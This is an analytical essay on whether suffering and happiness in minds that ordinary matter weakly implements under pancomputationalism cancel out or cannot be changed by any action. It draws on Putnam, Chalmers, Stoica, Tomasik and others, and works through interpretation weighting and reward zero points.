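# Whether the welfare of minds weakly implemented in ordinary matter cancels out or cannot be changed

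## What the argument claims

Pancomputationalism is the view that physical systems in general perform computations. The strong form discussed here holds that every sufficiently large physical system implements every computation under some interpretation, where an interpretation is a rule that maps the states of the system onto the states of the computation. A rock or a cloud of gas would then be running a word processor, a chess program, and anything else a computer could run. Philosophers of computation mostly regard this as a result to avoid. It matters for ethics because, on a popular theory of mind, running the right computation is enough to have an experience. If both views are true, the rock is also running minds, some of them in agony and some of them happy.

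Ordinary matter might weakly implement minds that suffer, and the universe contains far more rock and gas than brain, so anyone who wants to reduce suffering might worry about these minds. Two arguments would remove the worry. According to the cancellation argument, the suffering and happiness in ordinary matter add up to zero. According to the invariance argument, the total is the same whatever anyone does, even if it isn't zero. If either is right, people can choose between causes such as clinics and animal shelters without taking these minds into account. Published discussion is thin and consists mostly of essays and forum threads. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, worked out much of the background on the website Reducing Suffering.

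### Reading a computation into a gas

Mathematicians study computation in the abstract, as a set of states with rules for getting from one to the next. To say that a physical device performs a computation, one needs a way to match its physical states with the abstract ones. For a laptop, engineers do this by convention, counting one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. Tomasik gives an example of how the choice of convention affects which computation a device counts as performing. A device takes in 0001 and 0001 and puts out 0010. Under the ordinary reading, it has added 1 and 1 to get 2. If the digits are read from right to left, the same physical process has turned 8 and 8 into 4. If they are read in the usual order but with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped, it has turned 14 and 14 into 13.

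On the most permissive account of computation, the "simple mapping account", a system performs a computation whenever some mapping lines up the system's successive physical states with the successive states of the computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. A NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) produces the same sequence when its output feeds back into it, so on the simple mapping account the rock is a NOT gate.

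Tomasik's own illustration uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of instructions. This one uses only three squares of tape, so five numbers describe it completely at any moment: the contents of the three squares, the machine's internal state and the head's position. Tomasik matches each number to one of five gas molecules drifting in a box and considers the molecules at three moments, one for each of three successive configurations of the machine. Tomasik then assigns a meaning to each molecule's position at each moment. For instance, molecule 3 being at the point (2.402347, 4.12384, 0.283001) "means" that the third square holds a 0. Under these fifteen assignments, the gas has passed through the three configurations in the right order.

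Someone could have written a list to fit any fifteen positions the molecules happened to occupy, and a different list for the same positions would have yielded a different machine. A computation on the scale of a human mind would need vastly more molecules, more moments and an extremely long list, but a wall has enough molecules. Tomasik quotes Paul Almond, who thinks that even a single electron would be enough, given a sufficiently complex interpretation. Tomasik doubts that because, on the usual definition, each state of the computation needs its own physical state.

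The list is plainly suspect. Writing it requires already knowing what the Turing machine does at each step, so all the computing happens in the writing, and the gas only supplies something to label. In *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher calls such contrived interpretations "joke interpretations". It is hard to say exactly what, if anything, disqualifies them.

### From the theorem to faint minds

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. He aimed it at computational functionalism, the theory that to have a mind is to implement the right computation, whatever the material. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* (Percy 2024) reports that functionalism in the broad sense was the most popular account of consciousness in a 2020 survey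 of philosophers, though the survey did not offer the computational version as a separate option.

If the theorem holds and functionalism is true, a rock has a great many minds, and so does everything else. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* concludes that a single human brain would then implement infinitely many functional organisations at once, each of them a different mind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that one must then either accept an extreme panpsychism, on which mind is everywhere, or give up the principle that some computation is sufficient for a mind. Putnam gave up the principle, while Chalmers wanted to keep it and so attacked the theorem.

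The standard objection, which Chalmers pressed, is that implementation requires reliable physical transitions as well as a mapping. Whenever the system is in the state that stands for A, it must go on to the state that stands for B, and it would have to do so in other circumstances too. The five molecules fail this test. If a stray collision had nudged molecule 3 just before the second moment, the list would have had no entry for its new position and the mapping to the Turing machine would have failed, whereas a laptop keeps computing after a small knock. But reliability is not enough, because Chalmers himself showed that any system containing something like a clock and something like a dial passes the reliability test for every automaton that takes no input. He therefore looked for a richer class of automata and a stricter account of what it takes to implement one.

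The Brains Blog's *Does Every Physical System Compute?* reports that virtually everyone who writes on the philosophy of computation rejects the strong form of pancomputationalism because it trivialises the claim that something computes. They have not agreed on a replacement. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that even under theories that tie computation to real mechanisms, an observer still has to choose the states, the boundaries of the system and the mapping. They conclude that consciousness depends on physical organisation of the kind found in metabolism, and that computation does not suffice for it.

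Both sides of this dispute deny that the rock has a mind. Chalmers holds that the rock does not implement the relevant computations, and Bishop and Nasuto hold that implementing them would not be enough. Faint minds in matter are a problem only for someone who accepts both Bishop and Nasuto's view that computation is relative to an interpretation and Chalmers's view that the right computation makes a mind. Tomasik accepts both. Putnam thought that the theorem refuted functionalism, but Tomasik argues in Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?* that a functionalist can accept the theorem and conclude that very simple systems, too, have minds that matter to some degree.

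Tomasik defends the words "some degree" with an analogy. Any sufficiently large block of matter contains the shape of a table, if we imagine carving it out. Being a table is still a matter of shape, but some objects are much more naturally described as tables than others. Tomasik thinks the same is true of minds, because he holds that consciousness is not an extra property, beyond the physics, that a system either has or lacks. A dog and a wall differ in how well they can be described as having a mind. Knowing that thirst signals are firing in a dog's brain lets us predict that the dog will soon go to its water bowl, whereas finding "thirst signals" in a wall, under a suitable interpretation of its molecules, doesn't help us predict where the molecules will go next. Tomasik therefore gives the interpretation of the wall very little weight, but he sees no reason to give it exactly none. A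 weakly implemented mind is one that a system implements only under such poor interpretations.

The analogy is persuasive, but it depends on denying that consciousness is a further fact. A reader who thinks there either is or is not something it is like to be the wall will not accept a sliding scale because of a comparison with furniture. Such a reader could still use the scale to measure how likely each interpretation is to be right, and Tomasik himself remarks that one can think of the numbers as probabilities in some sense.

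### Adding up the interpretations

Once interpretations count to different degrees, one can add them up. Tomasik's proposal is to use all of them at once. Let p be a physical system and i an interpretation of it, and write c(p,i) for the computation that p performs under i. Let V(c) be the moral value of a computation: positive if it is a happy mind, negative if it is a suffering one, zero if it is a spreadsheet. Finally, let w(p,i) be the weight of the interpretation, a number for how much it counts. Then

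value of p = Σᵢ w(p,i) · V(c(p,i)), where Σᵢ w(p,i) = 1.

The second condition means that each system has one unit of weight, divided among all its interpretations. Suppose a pebble has 0.98 of its weight on computations that involve no welfare, 0.015 on minds suffering at −100 and 0.005 on happy minds at +100. (The real weights on minds would be vastly smaller.) The suffering contributes −1.5 and the happiness +0.5, so the pebble's value, or net welfare, is −1. Its gross welfare, the sum of the two amounts ignoring their signs, is 2.

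Because the weights sum to 1, the value of a system is a weighted average over its interpretations. A pebble's importance therefore depends on the share of the weight given to interpretations that find minds in it, not on how many minds someone can read into it. Tomasik would give contrived interpretations a smaller share than natural ones. The formula applies to one system at a time, so getting a total for all the matter in the universe requires summing over systems. Tomasik counts any subset of the universe as a system, including a wall, its left half and each of its bricks, so summing over all of them would count the same atoms many times. Some convention has to determine which systems to include, and two people with different conventions could reach different totals from the same physics.

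Whatever the convention, low weights do not guarantee a small total, so the faintness of these minds is not enough to dismiss the question. Tomasik's rough figures are 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms in the observable universe and 10¹⁰ humans on Earth. If a single atom mattered 10⁻⁷⁰ times as much as a person, the atoms together would matter as much as humanity. Tomasik was writing about the sentience of simple physical processes in general, but the same multiplication applies to any tiny weight given to enough systems.

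### What an action changes

Now consider a choice between two actions, A and B. Divide the value of each outcome into a part O, which comes from ordinary minds such as those of people and animals, and a part M, the matter term, which comes from weakly implemented ones. On an additive theory of value, where the value of an outcome is the sum of separate contributions from each individual, the difference between the two actions is

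[O(A) − O(B)] + [M(A) − M(B)].

Ordinary moral reasoning considers only the first bracket. Suppose O is 120 if one builds a clinic (A) and 100 if one builds a library (B), so the clinic is ahead by 20. Suppose M is −1,100 with the clinic and −1,000 with the library, because the two projects leave matter arranged differently. The second bracket is then −100 and the sum is −80, so the library comes out ahead. A 10% difference in M has reversed a ranking that seemed clear from O alone.

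The verdict stands even if the second bracket is not zero, as long as it is too small to reverse the sign of the first. A second bracket of −5, for example, would have left the clinic ahead. But M may be astronomically larger than O, so a tiny proportional change in M could outweigh anything that happens to people. People who want to set the matter term aside therefore usually look for a reason why the second bracket should be exactly zero. There are three such reasons, and people confuse them because each makes it natural to say that the matter term "cancels".

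The cancellation argument proper claims that M is zero under every action. Two interpretations of the same system are counterparts if they describe equally intense minds, one suffering and one happy. If a mind at −100 and its counterpart at +100 each have a weight of 0.01, the pair contributes −1 + 1 = 0. If every interpretation with any welfare belongs to such a pair, every system sums to zero and so does M, however much gross welfare there is. This is a claim about what the matter contains, and it also requires that equal amounts of happiness and suffering offset each other exactly. For someone who holds that suffering counts double, the same pair comes to −2 + 1 = −1, and a universe balanced in this way is bad overall. Tomasik likewise notes that views on which suffering matters more than happiness have an asymmetry from the start.

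A weaker claim concerns only what people know. In 2006 Tomasik wrote in an email that since nobody has any idea what it is like to be a rock, the expected change in the welfare of nonliving matter from any action might be zero, and that people have no way of knowing whether newly created asteroids would be happy or unhappy on balance. Arepo, a commenter on the web forum Felicifia, reached a similar conclusion from the general principle that, with no information to go on, people should assume that the possibilities they are ignorant about have equal expected value. On this argument from ignorance, M(A) − M(B) may well be large. The clinic might make the matter term 1,000 better than the library would, or 1,000 worse. If the two are equally likely, the expected difference is zero and the clinic keeps its expected lead of 20, although the real difference is either 1,020 or −980. A small change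 in the odds can also reverse the ranking. If they move from 50–50 to 52–48 against the clinic, the expected value of M(A) − M(B) becomes −40 and the library is ahead. Tomasik later came to think that the argument was too hasty, because a little more reflection might turn up some reason to expect an imbalance.

Invariance requires neither balance nor ignorance. Suppose M is −1,000 with either the clinic or the library, so that suffering in matter far outweighs happiness, and suppose everybody knows this. The totals are 120 − 1,000 = −880 for the clinic and 100 − 1,000 = −900 for the library, so the clinic is still ahead by exactly 20. Invariance can therefore hold where cancellation fails, but a proof of cancellation would also prove invariance, because an M that is zero under every action is constant. So an objector who finds a suffering interpretation without a happy counterpart has damaged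 the cancellation argument but not yet the invariance argument.

One reason to expect M to be constant comes from pancomputationalism. If every large system implements every computation, then rearranging matter never adds or removes a mind. But M also depends on the weight each mind gets, and the weights might change when the state of the physical system does. Another reason comes from physics. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, considers the idea that sentience is proportional to mass and energy, in which case the conservation of mass-energy would stop anyone from changing how much sentience exists. Tomasik finds the proportionality implausible, and even if it held, the amount of suffering could still change. A thousand units of experience might divide into 600 happy and 400 suffering after one action, and 400 happy and 600 suffering after another.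 Gross welfare would be 1,000 both times, but M would be +200 after the first action and −200 after the second. The argument requires the value of the matter term to stay constant under whichever theory one is using.

Cancellation depends on whether every suffering interpretation of a system has a happy counterpart, and whether the two carry equal weight. A small but systematic imbalance across 10⁸⁰ atoms would leave a large remainder. The argument from ignorance depends on whether having no idea which way the balance tips justifies an expectation of exactly zero. Invariance depends on whether people, or a much more capable civilisation, could change the total by rearranging matter, and it leaves open what there is to choose if every possible experience exists regardless. Even if M is constant, it may still matter on a theory of value that considers more than differences. If there is infinitely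 much matter, M(A) and M(B) may both be infinite, and subtracting one from the other would then give no definite answer.

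## Does every suffering interpretation have a happy counterpart?

In an online debate, a critic of functionalism gave the example of shaking a bag of popcorn. Under one mapping from the kernels' movements to the states of a computation, the bag simulates the brain of a sleepy cat, while under another it simulates suffering on the scale of several genocides. The critic argued that nobody has a principled way to choose between the two mappings, so nobody can tell whether shaking popcorn is terrible.

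The freedom to choose how physical states map to computations also gives some support to the cancellation argument. If it lets someone interpret an object as simulating suffering minds, it also lets them interpret the same object as simulating a city full of contented people. But one happy interpretation isn't enough, because each suffering mind needs its own counterpart with enough happiness to offset its suffering.

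### Opposite computations in one run

In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) works out how much of this freedom remains in an ordinary computer. The argument starts with a device that has a knob (positions a and b), a switch (c and d) and a pointer (x and y). The pointer goes to y when the knob is at b and the switch is at c, and to x otherwise. To read the device as a logic gate, one must choose which position of each part means "true", which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conventions. If b, c and y mean "true", the pointer reads "true" only when both inputs do, so the device is an AND gate. If they mean "false" instead, the pointer reads "false" only when both inputs do, so the same device is an OR gate. The other six conventions give six other gates.

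Stoica then proves a theorem about whole programs. Suppose a program keeps its input in memory throughout and contains a clock that never shows the same time twice. An input of three bits allows eight possible runs. No two runs share a state, because their stored inputs differ, and no run repeats a state, because its clock never repeats a time. Any two runs can therefore be swapped without breaking the rule that takes each state to the next. Under the swapped reading, the final state for one input counts as the final state for the other. For an input of n bits, each pair of inputs has at least (2ⁿ − 2)! such rereadings, which for three bits is 720.

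For example, suppose two friends want to divide three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. The program tests only the division in which one friend takes all 60 cents, so it reports a difference of 60. The difference for any other division is 60 minus twice the value of the coins that friend hands over. If that friend hands over both 10s and two of the 5s, the difference is 60 − 2 × 30 = 0, and the division is fair. The same subtraction gives the differences for all 64 divisions from the single test.

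Stoica anticipates the complaint that this rule just undoes the calculation and does it again. The reply, that the rule gets to the answer in one step, doesn't quite answer the complaint, because nobody can write the rule without knowing what the coins are worth, and anyone who knows that can find the fair division without the computer. This is a mild joke interpretation, but Tomasik's scheme still counts it.

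Suppose a program simulates a person opening a letter, and the input determines whether the news is good or bad. By the theorem, the bad-news run is also the good-news run under another convention. This is what Stoica means by writing that a computer would have "different, possibly opposite thoughts" at once. But the theorem only lets us swap runs that the program already has. Suppose the eight runs of a three-bit program have welfare values of −5, −5, −3, −3, −1, −1, 0 and +2. A run at −5 can be reinterpreted as the run at +2, but no swap produces a +5. That would require mapping the machine onto a different program, as the looser popcorn mappings do.

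### Renaming a state and changing the computation

Renaming the states in a suffering interpretation doesn't produce a happy counterpart. When an animal touches a hot plate, it may go into some internal state, pull its paw away and avoid the plate from then on. For a functionalist, that state is pain because of what causes it and what it leads to, and calling it "bliss" changes neither.

Changing the material doesn't turn suffering into happiness either. Tomasik notes on Reducing Suffering that, on one hypothesis, the brain uses dopamine to signal that things went better than expected and serotonin to signal that they went worse, and that it could just as easily have been the other way round. If someone swapped the two chemicals throughout a brain, along with everything that responds to them, a functionalist would expect the person to feel exactly as before. The same goes for a program that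 flips the sign of its rewards and minimises them instead of maximising them. These are all cases of relabelling, in which the names or materials change but every relation between the states stays the same, and so does the valence.

A happy counterpart requires remapping, which matches the same physical states with a different computation. In the new computation, the state that follows contact with the plate has to make the animal seek more contact instead of avoiding it. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams 2026), a review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, calls this the difference between "more-of-this" and "less-of-this" motivation. Remapping has to reverse that motivation and everything that depends on it.

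It isn't obvious which kind Stoica's swap is. It looks like a relabelling because it preserves which state follows which, but any two runs of the same length that never repeat a state share that pattern. If a mind had no more structure than that, the person with good news and the person with bad news would be the same mind, and so would a spreadsheet that ran for equally long. A functionalist therefore needs finer structure to tell minds apart. Chalmers supplies it by dividing each state into parts and requiring the parts of the computation to match parts of the physical system.

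The finer structure means that the swap changes the computation, but it may also rule the swap out, because the swapped reading generally won't match part to part. Stoica rejects Chalmers's requirement that the parts match. He argues that a universal computer can simulate machines whose states have quite different parts, so there would be no universal computers if implementation had to preserve the parts. Stoica's swap therefore yields a happy counterpart only for someone who uses fine structure to decide which mind a computation is but not which mappings are allowed. That position is coherent, and Tomasik's scheme comes close to it, since it rules out no mapping.

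### Counting the runs

Once every mapping is allowed, one can count them. Suppose a physical system passes through T distinct states, s₁ to s_T, and a computation has a finite number of possible states. A state-by-state mapping assigns one computational state to each physical state, and a run is an ordered list of T computational states. Each run comes from exactly one mapping, which sends s₁ to the first state on the list, s₂ to the second, and so on. Changing any of these assignments would produce a different run. Mappings and runs therefore match one to one.

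With two computational states, 0 and 1, and three physical moments, there are eight mappings and eight runs, and each run comes from exactly one mapping. The run 101, for example, comes only from the mapping that sends s₁ to 1, s₂ to 0 and s₃ to 1. The physical states have to be distinct, because if the system were back in its first state at the third moment, any mapping would give both moments the same value, and only 000, 010, 101 and 111 would be possible. Putnam's theorem has the same condition, and Stoica gives a short proof of the theorem that builds the mapping in much this way, by looking up the time at which the system was in each state. Mappings and runs also match one to one if we count only the runs that obey some program's rules and the mappings that produce them.

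Now put this into Tomasik's formula, with the same weight for every interpretation. If there are N runs, each has a weight of 1/N, and the value of the system is

(V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N,

which is the mean value of all the possible runs. Suppose there are 1,000 runs, of which 300 are minds suffering at −1, 200 are happy minds at +1 and 500 involve no welfare. The sum is −300 + 200 = −100, and the value of the system is −0.1.

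In this example, every suffering interpretation has a happy interpretation of equal intensity, because there is always some run at +1. The total is still negative, because only 200 of the 300 suffering runs can each be matched with a different happy run. So even if everything in a rock has its opposite somewhere in the rock, the welfare may not cancel out. Cancellation requires the whole collection of possible minds to balance, which can happen without exact pairs, since 100 happy runs at +3 would also balance 300 suffering runs at −1. The freedom to map a rock onto anything doesn't show that the collection balances.

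The formula now depends on the physical system only through the number of states it passed through. It gives −0.1 for both a bag of popcorn and a human brain with the same T, which is a good reason to doubt equal weights. Stoica's paper gives another. If every reading of your brain were equally a mind, most of those minds would hold very inconsistent beliefs, because there are vastly more ways to be inconsistent than consistent. You find your own beliefs reasonably consistent, so either you have been extraordinarily lucky or minds are not computations. Stoica calculates that someone who began at even odds on whether minds are computations should end up almost certain that they are not. A functionalist can avoid that conclusion by denying that the inconsistent readings count equally, but then the simple mean no longer gives the right total.

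A mirror would still guarantee a mean of zero. A mirror is an operation that turns each run into another of equal and opposite value and never turns two runs into the same one. If possible minds had one, we would know the mean without counting them. The obvious candidate is to reverse the sign of whatever makes an experience good or bad, so it matters whether a computation's workings fix that sign.

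### What behaviour reveals about sign

How a system works gives us some evidence about how to interpret it. Tomasik's example on Reducing Suffering is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that tries actions and adjusts its behaviour in response to numerical rewards. The agent takes an action A three times, receives the binary rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111, and keeps taking A. The next three rewards are 1111, 1011 and 1000, after which it avoids A. The table gives three ways to read those numbers.

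| Reward received | Unsigned | Signed | Signed, plus 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 0110 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| 0111 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| 1111 | 15 | −1 | 8 |
| 1011 | 11 | −5 | 4 |
| 1000 | 8 | −8 | 1 |

On the unsigned reading, the agent gives up A just after receiving its three largest rewards ever, whereas on the signed reading (two's complement, the usual way for computers to store negative numbers), it gives up A after three punishments. Tomasik concludes that the signed reading is more plausible, though a more complicated story could still support the unsigned one. The agent's behaviour is therefore a reason to prefer one reading, and someone who wants the last three rewards to be pleasures would have to reinterpret the agent's learning as well as the numbers.

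But the last column explains the behaviour just as well. Suppose the agent can instead take action B, whose reward is 0 on the signed reading and therefore 9 once we add 9 to every reward. A's reward starts above B's and later falls below it, so the agent switches to B on both readings. Yet in the last column nothing bad ever happens to the agent, because its rewards only fall from very good to slightly good. Its behaviour shows how the rewards rank, but not where zero is.

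This holds for any task that goes on for ever with discounted rewards. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … in total. If we add a constant c to every reward, the total rises by

c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1 − γ),

which is the same for every policy. With γ = 0.9, earning 2 at every step is worth 20 and earning 1 is worth 10. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the two policies are worth −10 and −20. The first is still better, by the same margin, so the best policy hasn't changed. One agent has a life of steady reward and the other a life of steady punishment, and they do exactly the same things.

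A real learner may behave differently after such a shift because it has to find the best policy by trial and error. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that adding a constant to a problem's rewards makes standard learning methods perform much worse. Methods that first subtract the average reward aren't affected, so the behavior of an agent that uses one doesn't show where its zero lies.

Whether possible minds balance can depend on where we set the zero point of welfare, even if their behaviour stays the same. If we move the zero so that each of the 500 minds in the 1,000 runs comes out 0.2 better, there are 300 minds at −0.8 and 200 at +1.2. The total is −240 + 240 = 0, so the rock is balanced. If each mind comes out 0.4 better instead, the mean across all 1,000 runs is +0.1, and the rock is good overall.

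### Where a zero could come from

The constant dropped out of the calculation because every policy collected the same number of rewards. It matters if the agent can choose how many to collect. An agent that gets −1 at every step and can end the task for 0 will end it. If we add 3 to the reward for each step and leave the exit at 0, the agent will stay. Choices about how many experiences to have can therefore show where the zero point between good and bad experiences lies, even though choices between kinds of experience can't.

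*AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 study from the Center for AI Safety, tries something like this with language models. It finds a zero point in the preferences that the models express and scores types of conversation around it. Positive personal reflection scores +2.30, legal and compliance tasks +0.13, nonsensical input −0.04 and attempts to break the model's safety rules −1.63. Models given a command to end the conversation tended to use it more in low-scoring ones. Williams points out that this link was much stronger in some models than in others. The link also might not reflect welfare, since a model that has learned which topics are improper could end those conversations and report that they made it sad. The experimenters did not test whether models would use a command to prolong good conversations, which is the other half of the behaviour that would identify a zero point.

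More generally, a choice to stay in a room shows only that the room is better than whatever lies outside, since leaving it isn't ceasing to exist. Someone might stay indoors because the party is good, or stay in a freezing hut because the blizzard outside is worse. Even where the alternative is an end to all experience, the zero point between good and bad experiences doesn't seem to depend on having the choice. People who know exactly when they will die, and can't do anything about it, can still tell a toothache from a good meal.

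The zero point between pleasure and pain could also be the agent's own average reward. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, imagines a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy, which compares its current reward with its historical average. Rewards well above the average would represent conscious pleasure, and rewards well below it conscious pain. He uses the robot to show how easily a trivial machine can satisfy a theory of consciousness, not to settle where zero lies. But if zero were the average over a whole life, the deviations from it would always add up to zero. For example, if nine rewards are 11 and one is 1, the average is 10, and the deviations are nine times +1 and once −9. Pleasure and pain would then balance in every mind by definition, with no need for a happy counterpart.

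Measuring welfare by deviations from the average makes cancellation too easy, because a creature in the same severe pain from birth to death would have no deviations and would count as neutral. The cancellation is also fragile. If only deviations larger than 5 are felt, the nine small pleasures in the example no longer count, but the −9 does. And if the robot compares each reward with the average so far, a life of 10, 8, 6 and 4 has deviations of −2, −3 and −4, with no positive ones to offset them.

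Prediction error is a close relative of the average. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, collects 13 proposals about which workings make an experience pleasant or unpleasant, and one of them derives emotions from predictions about the body's internal signals and the errors in those predictions. Reinforcement learners compute a quantity of this kind, r + γE′ − E, where E is the future reward the agent expected before a step and E′ is what it expects afterwards. If we add c to every reward and let the agent learn the new values, E and E′ both rise by c/(1 − γ), and the error changes by

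c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = c − c = 0.

So the shift does not change the zero point of prediction error. An awkward implication of prediction error is that someone told an hour ahead that a biscuit is coming gets a positive error at the announcement and none on eating the biscuit, although most people would say that eating it is the better part.

Other proposals start from what valence is. *The Pain Axis* (2026), another study of language models, lists the main rival theories of pain, which differ over whether pain has an opposite. If pain is a state that represents a bodily disturbance as bad for the subject, its opposite represents something as good. If pain is a command to protect a part of the body, one can at least imagine a command to seek more of the same contact. But if pain is the perception of a bodily disturbance, its opposite is the perception that nothing is wrong, which isn't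 pleasure. Campero's 13 include a theory on which pain occurs when signals of injury cross a threshold, which gives a natural zero for pain but not for pleasure.

Theories that treat pleasure and pain as commands look the most likely to give every suffering interpretation a happy counterpart, because "more of this" and "less of this" are opposites. Williams adds that valence moves people to act on the experience itself as well as on the world, as when someone takes a painkiller that does nothing for the injury. The neutral state might then be one that the subject has no urge to prolong or end. But people also cut short a mild pleasure to get to a greater one, so the relevant urge has to come from the state itself, not from comparing it with what comes next. It is hard to say what in a system's workings would distinguish these two kinds of urge.

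Even a clear zero point wouldn't guarantee every suffering interpretation a happy counterpart if pleasure and pain don't lie on one scale. Williams describes an experiment in which a small language model learned a maze game through reward and punishment. The model's activity for good squares was nearly the reverse of its activity for bad ones, as one would expect if both lay on a single scale. Williams doubts that the scale measures pleasure at all, since a chess player can register that a game is going badly without feeling bad. Neuroscientists haven't settled whether one mechanism in the brain varies around a zero or two separate mechanisms handle pleasantness and unpleasantness. If there are two, their ranges may differ. The worst pain a mind can have might be far more intense than the greatest pleasure, and then the most extreme suffering interpretations would have no equally intense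 happy counterparts.

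## Do the two counterparts carry equal weight?

Even if every suffering interpretation of a rock has an equally intense happy counterpart, the two cancel only if they have the same weight. Giving every interpretation the same weight would guarantee that, but a rock would then count for as much as a brain that passed through the same number of states. So the weights have to vary, and the cancellation argument works only if they are still equal within each pair.

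### Simplicity, reliability and robustness

Tomasik mainly suggests giving simpler interpretations more weight. An interpretation's weight is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that converts a complete description of the physical system into the matching description of the computation at every step. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an interpretation that takes 20 more bits to state has about a millionth of the weight. In a laptop, one rule about voltages covers every memory cell for as long as the machine runs. For the five gas molecules that "run" a Turing machine, the program needs a separate entry for each molecule at each moment, so it gets longer with every step.

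As Tomasik notes, this rule strongly favours computations that run for only a few steps, since even an arbitrary list is short if it has few entries. It also favours extremely simple computations. For example, any physical process quite reliably implements an automaton that only moves from one state to another, if we count everything before noon as the first state and everything after noon as the second. If computations this simple have any moral value, they might outweigh all complex minds, because they occur everywhere. Tomasik leaves open whether to give them only a tiny value or to accept that they dominate.

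An interpretation's weight can also depend on reliability, Chalmers's requirement that the system would have gone through the matching states under slightly different conditions. Counterfactual robustness further requires that the system would have followed the computation's other branches if the input had been different. Tomasik's example is a program that sends Santa Claus to New York if there is wind in London, and keeps the Earth going round the sun if there isn't. On a still day in London, the Earth does orbit the sun, so the world matches the program. But Santa wouldn't have set off if the wind had blown, so the interpretation gets less weight than it would in a world where the wind would have sent him to New York.

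On the strictest version, an interpretation has zero weight unless the system would have followed every branch. Mark Bishop, Nasuto's co-author, objects that experience would then depend on parts of a machine that do nothing. If we remove a section of a robot's program that a known input never uses, the robot still goes through the same states on that input, yet on the strict view its experience has changed. Tomasik makes the same point with a Python program that is conscious by Chalmers's standard. If we hard-code one input and delete the branches that the run never reaches, the program does roughly the same work on that input. But it can no longer handle any other input, so the strict view makes it less conscious. Tomasik shares Bishop's doubts and doesn't require robustness, though he still gives fragile interpretations much less weight.

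Both criteria can separate a suffering interpretation from its counterpart. When a dog pulls its paw off a hot plate, the pain reading also fits what the dog would have done in other circumstances, such as pulling away faster from a hotter plate. Someone who reads the dog as enjoying the plate has to count its retreat as an approach, the absence of contact as contact, and so on for everything the dog does. If they do this consistently, they have only renamed the states without changing their valence. If they stop halfway, the reading fails as soon as the dog does something new. So the pleasure reading gets much less weight.

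Neither reading of a rock would survive a small disturbance. If a reading must be robust to count, both get zero weight and nothing is left to cancel, except in the systems with a clock and a dial that Chalmers showed can pass his own test. If robustness isn't required, both readings keep a little weight, but not necessarily the same amount, even though they are equally fragile.

Tomasik also sketches a way to combine simplicity and fit in one formula, by pretending that a random computation c, under a random interpretation i, generated the physical system p. By Bayes' theorem,

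P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) · P(c, i),

and the probability on the left serves as the weight. P(c, i) is the prior, which penalises complicated computations and interpretations. P(p | c, i) is the likelihood, the probability that this computation would have produced exactly these physical states. If any voltage below 0.5 stands for 0, for example, a computational state of 0 is compatible with a voltage of 0.1 or 0.4, and one has to spread the probability over all such values.

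The likelihood can give the two counterparts very different weights. Suppose the happy reading gives each thing that happens 99% of the probability that the suffering reading gives it. After 1,000 steps, its likelihood is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1/23,000, of the other's. Tomasik also worries that, over a long run, the best predictor is the computation that consists of the laws of physics, with every particle standing for itself, so that computation may get all the weight. Functionalists wanted to describe minds at a higher level than particles, but the formula would then return them to the level of particles.

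### Almond, Oesterheld and Leuenberger

Tomasik doubted Paul Almond's view about the single electron, but Almond independently arrived at a similar weighting, with "measure" as the weight. In the comments on steven0461's forum post *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009), he wrote that a mind that is harder to find "exists with less measure" because a smaller proportion of all the possible programs that could look for something like it will find it.

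Another commenter, SilasBarta, objected that there is no mind in such cases, because the computation happens in the interpretation. An interpretation of a wall as a word processor has to keep growing as the word processor runs, whereas a real computer's screen and keyboard need no additions. SilasBarta proposed that a system partly implements a computation only if you can learn something about the computation's results by learning about the system.

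Almond had held a view like this in the 1990s but had given it up. He imagines a mind, running in a virtual world, that gradually encrypts itself so that each step makes it slightly harder to detect. Almond thinks the mind would notice nothing and its measure would fall. If it instead ceased to exist when the program needed to find it became as long as the mind's own program, a mind of 10²¹ bits would be fully conscious as long as a program of 10²¹ bits could find it, and would vanish if finding it took one bit more. Suppose there are two simulations of you, one about to see a red ball and the other, slightly better hidden, about to see a blue one. Almond thinks you should expect red a little more than blue, and more strongly as the encryption deepens, but never rule out blue.

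SilasBarta replied that if you need a longer program to find a program in the rock than the one you claim to have found, the best explanation is that you wrote it yourself. Almond answered that a computer would be just as useless if its output took almost that much work to decode, so there is no reason to draw the line where the search program becomes longer than the program it finds. With SilasBarta's cut-off, joke interpretations get no weight and the rock contains no minds. Without it, the rock contains an enormous number of very faint minds, and their welfare cancels out only if exactly as many search programs find the happy ones as find the suffering ones.

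In place of computations, Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, weights preferences. The setting is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that change state by fixed rules, which stands in for physics. Any pattern of cells counts as a possible agent. A utility function u gives a number to each whole history of the world, and Oesterheld asks how probable it is that u was the goal of whoever chose the pattern. Bayes' theorem gives the answer from a prior that favours simple utility functions and from the probability that a roughly rational agent with the goal u would have chosen this pattern. The welfare of the pattern in a history h is

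Σᵤ P(u | pattern) · u(h),

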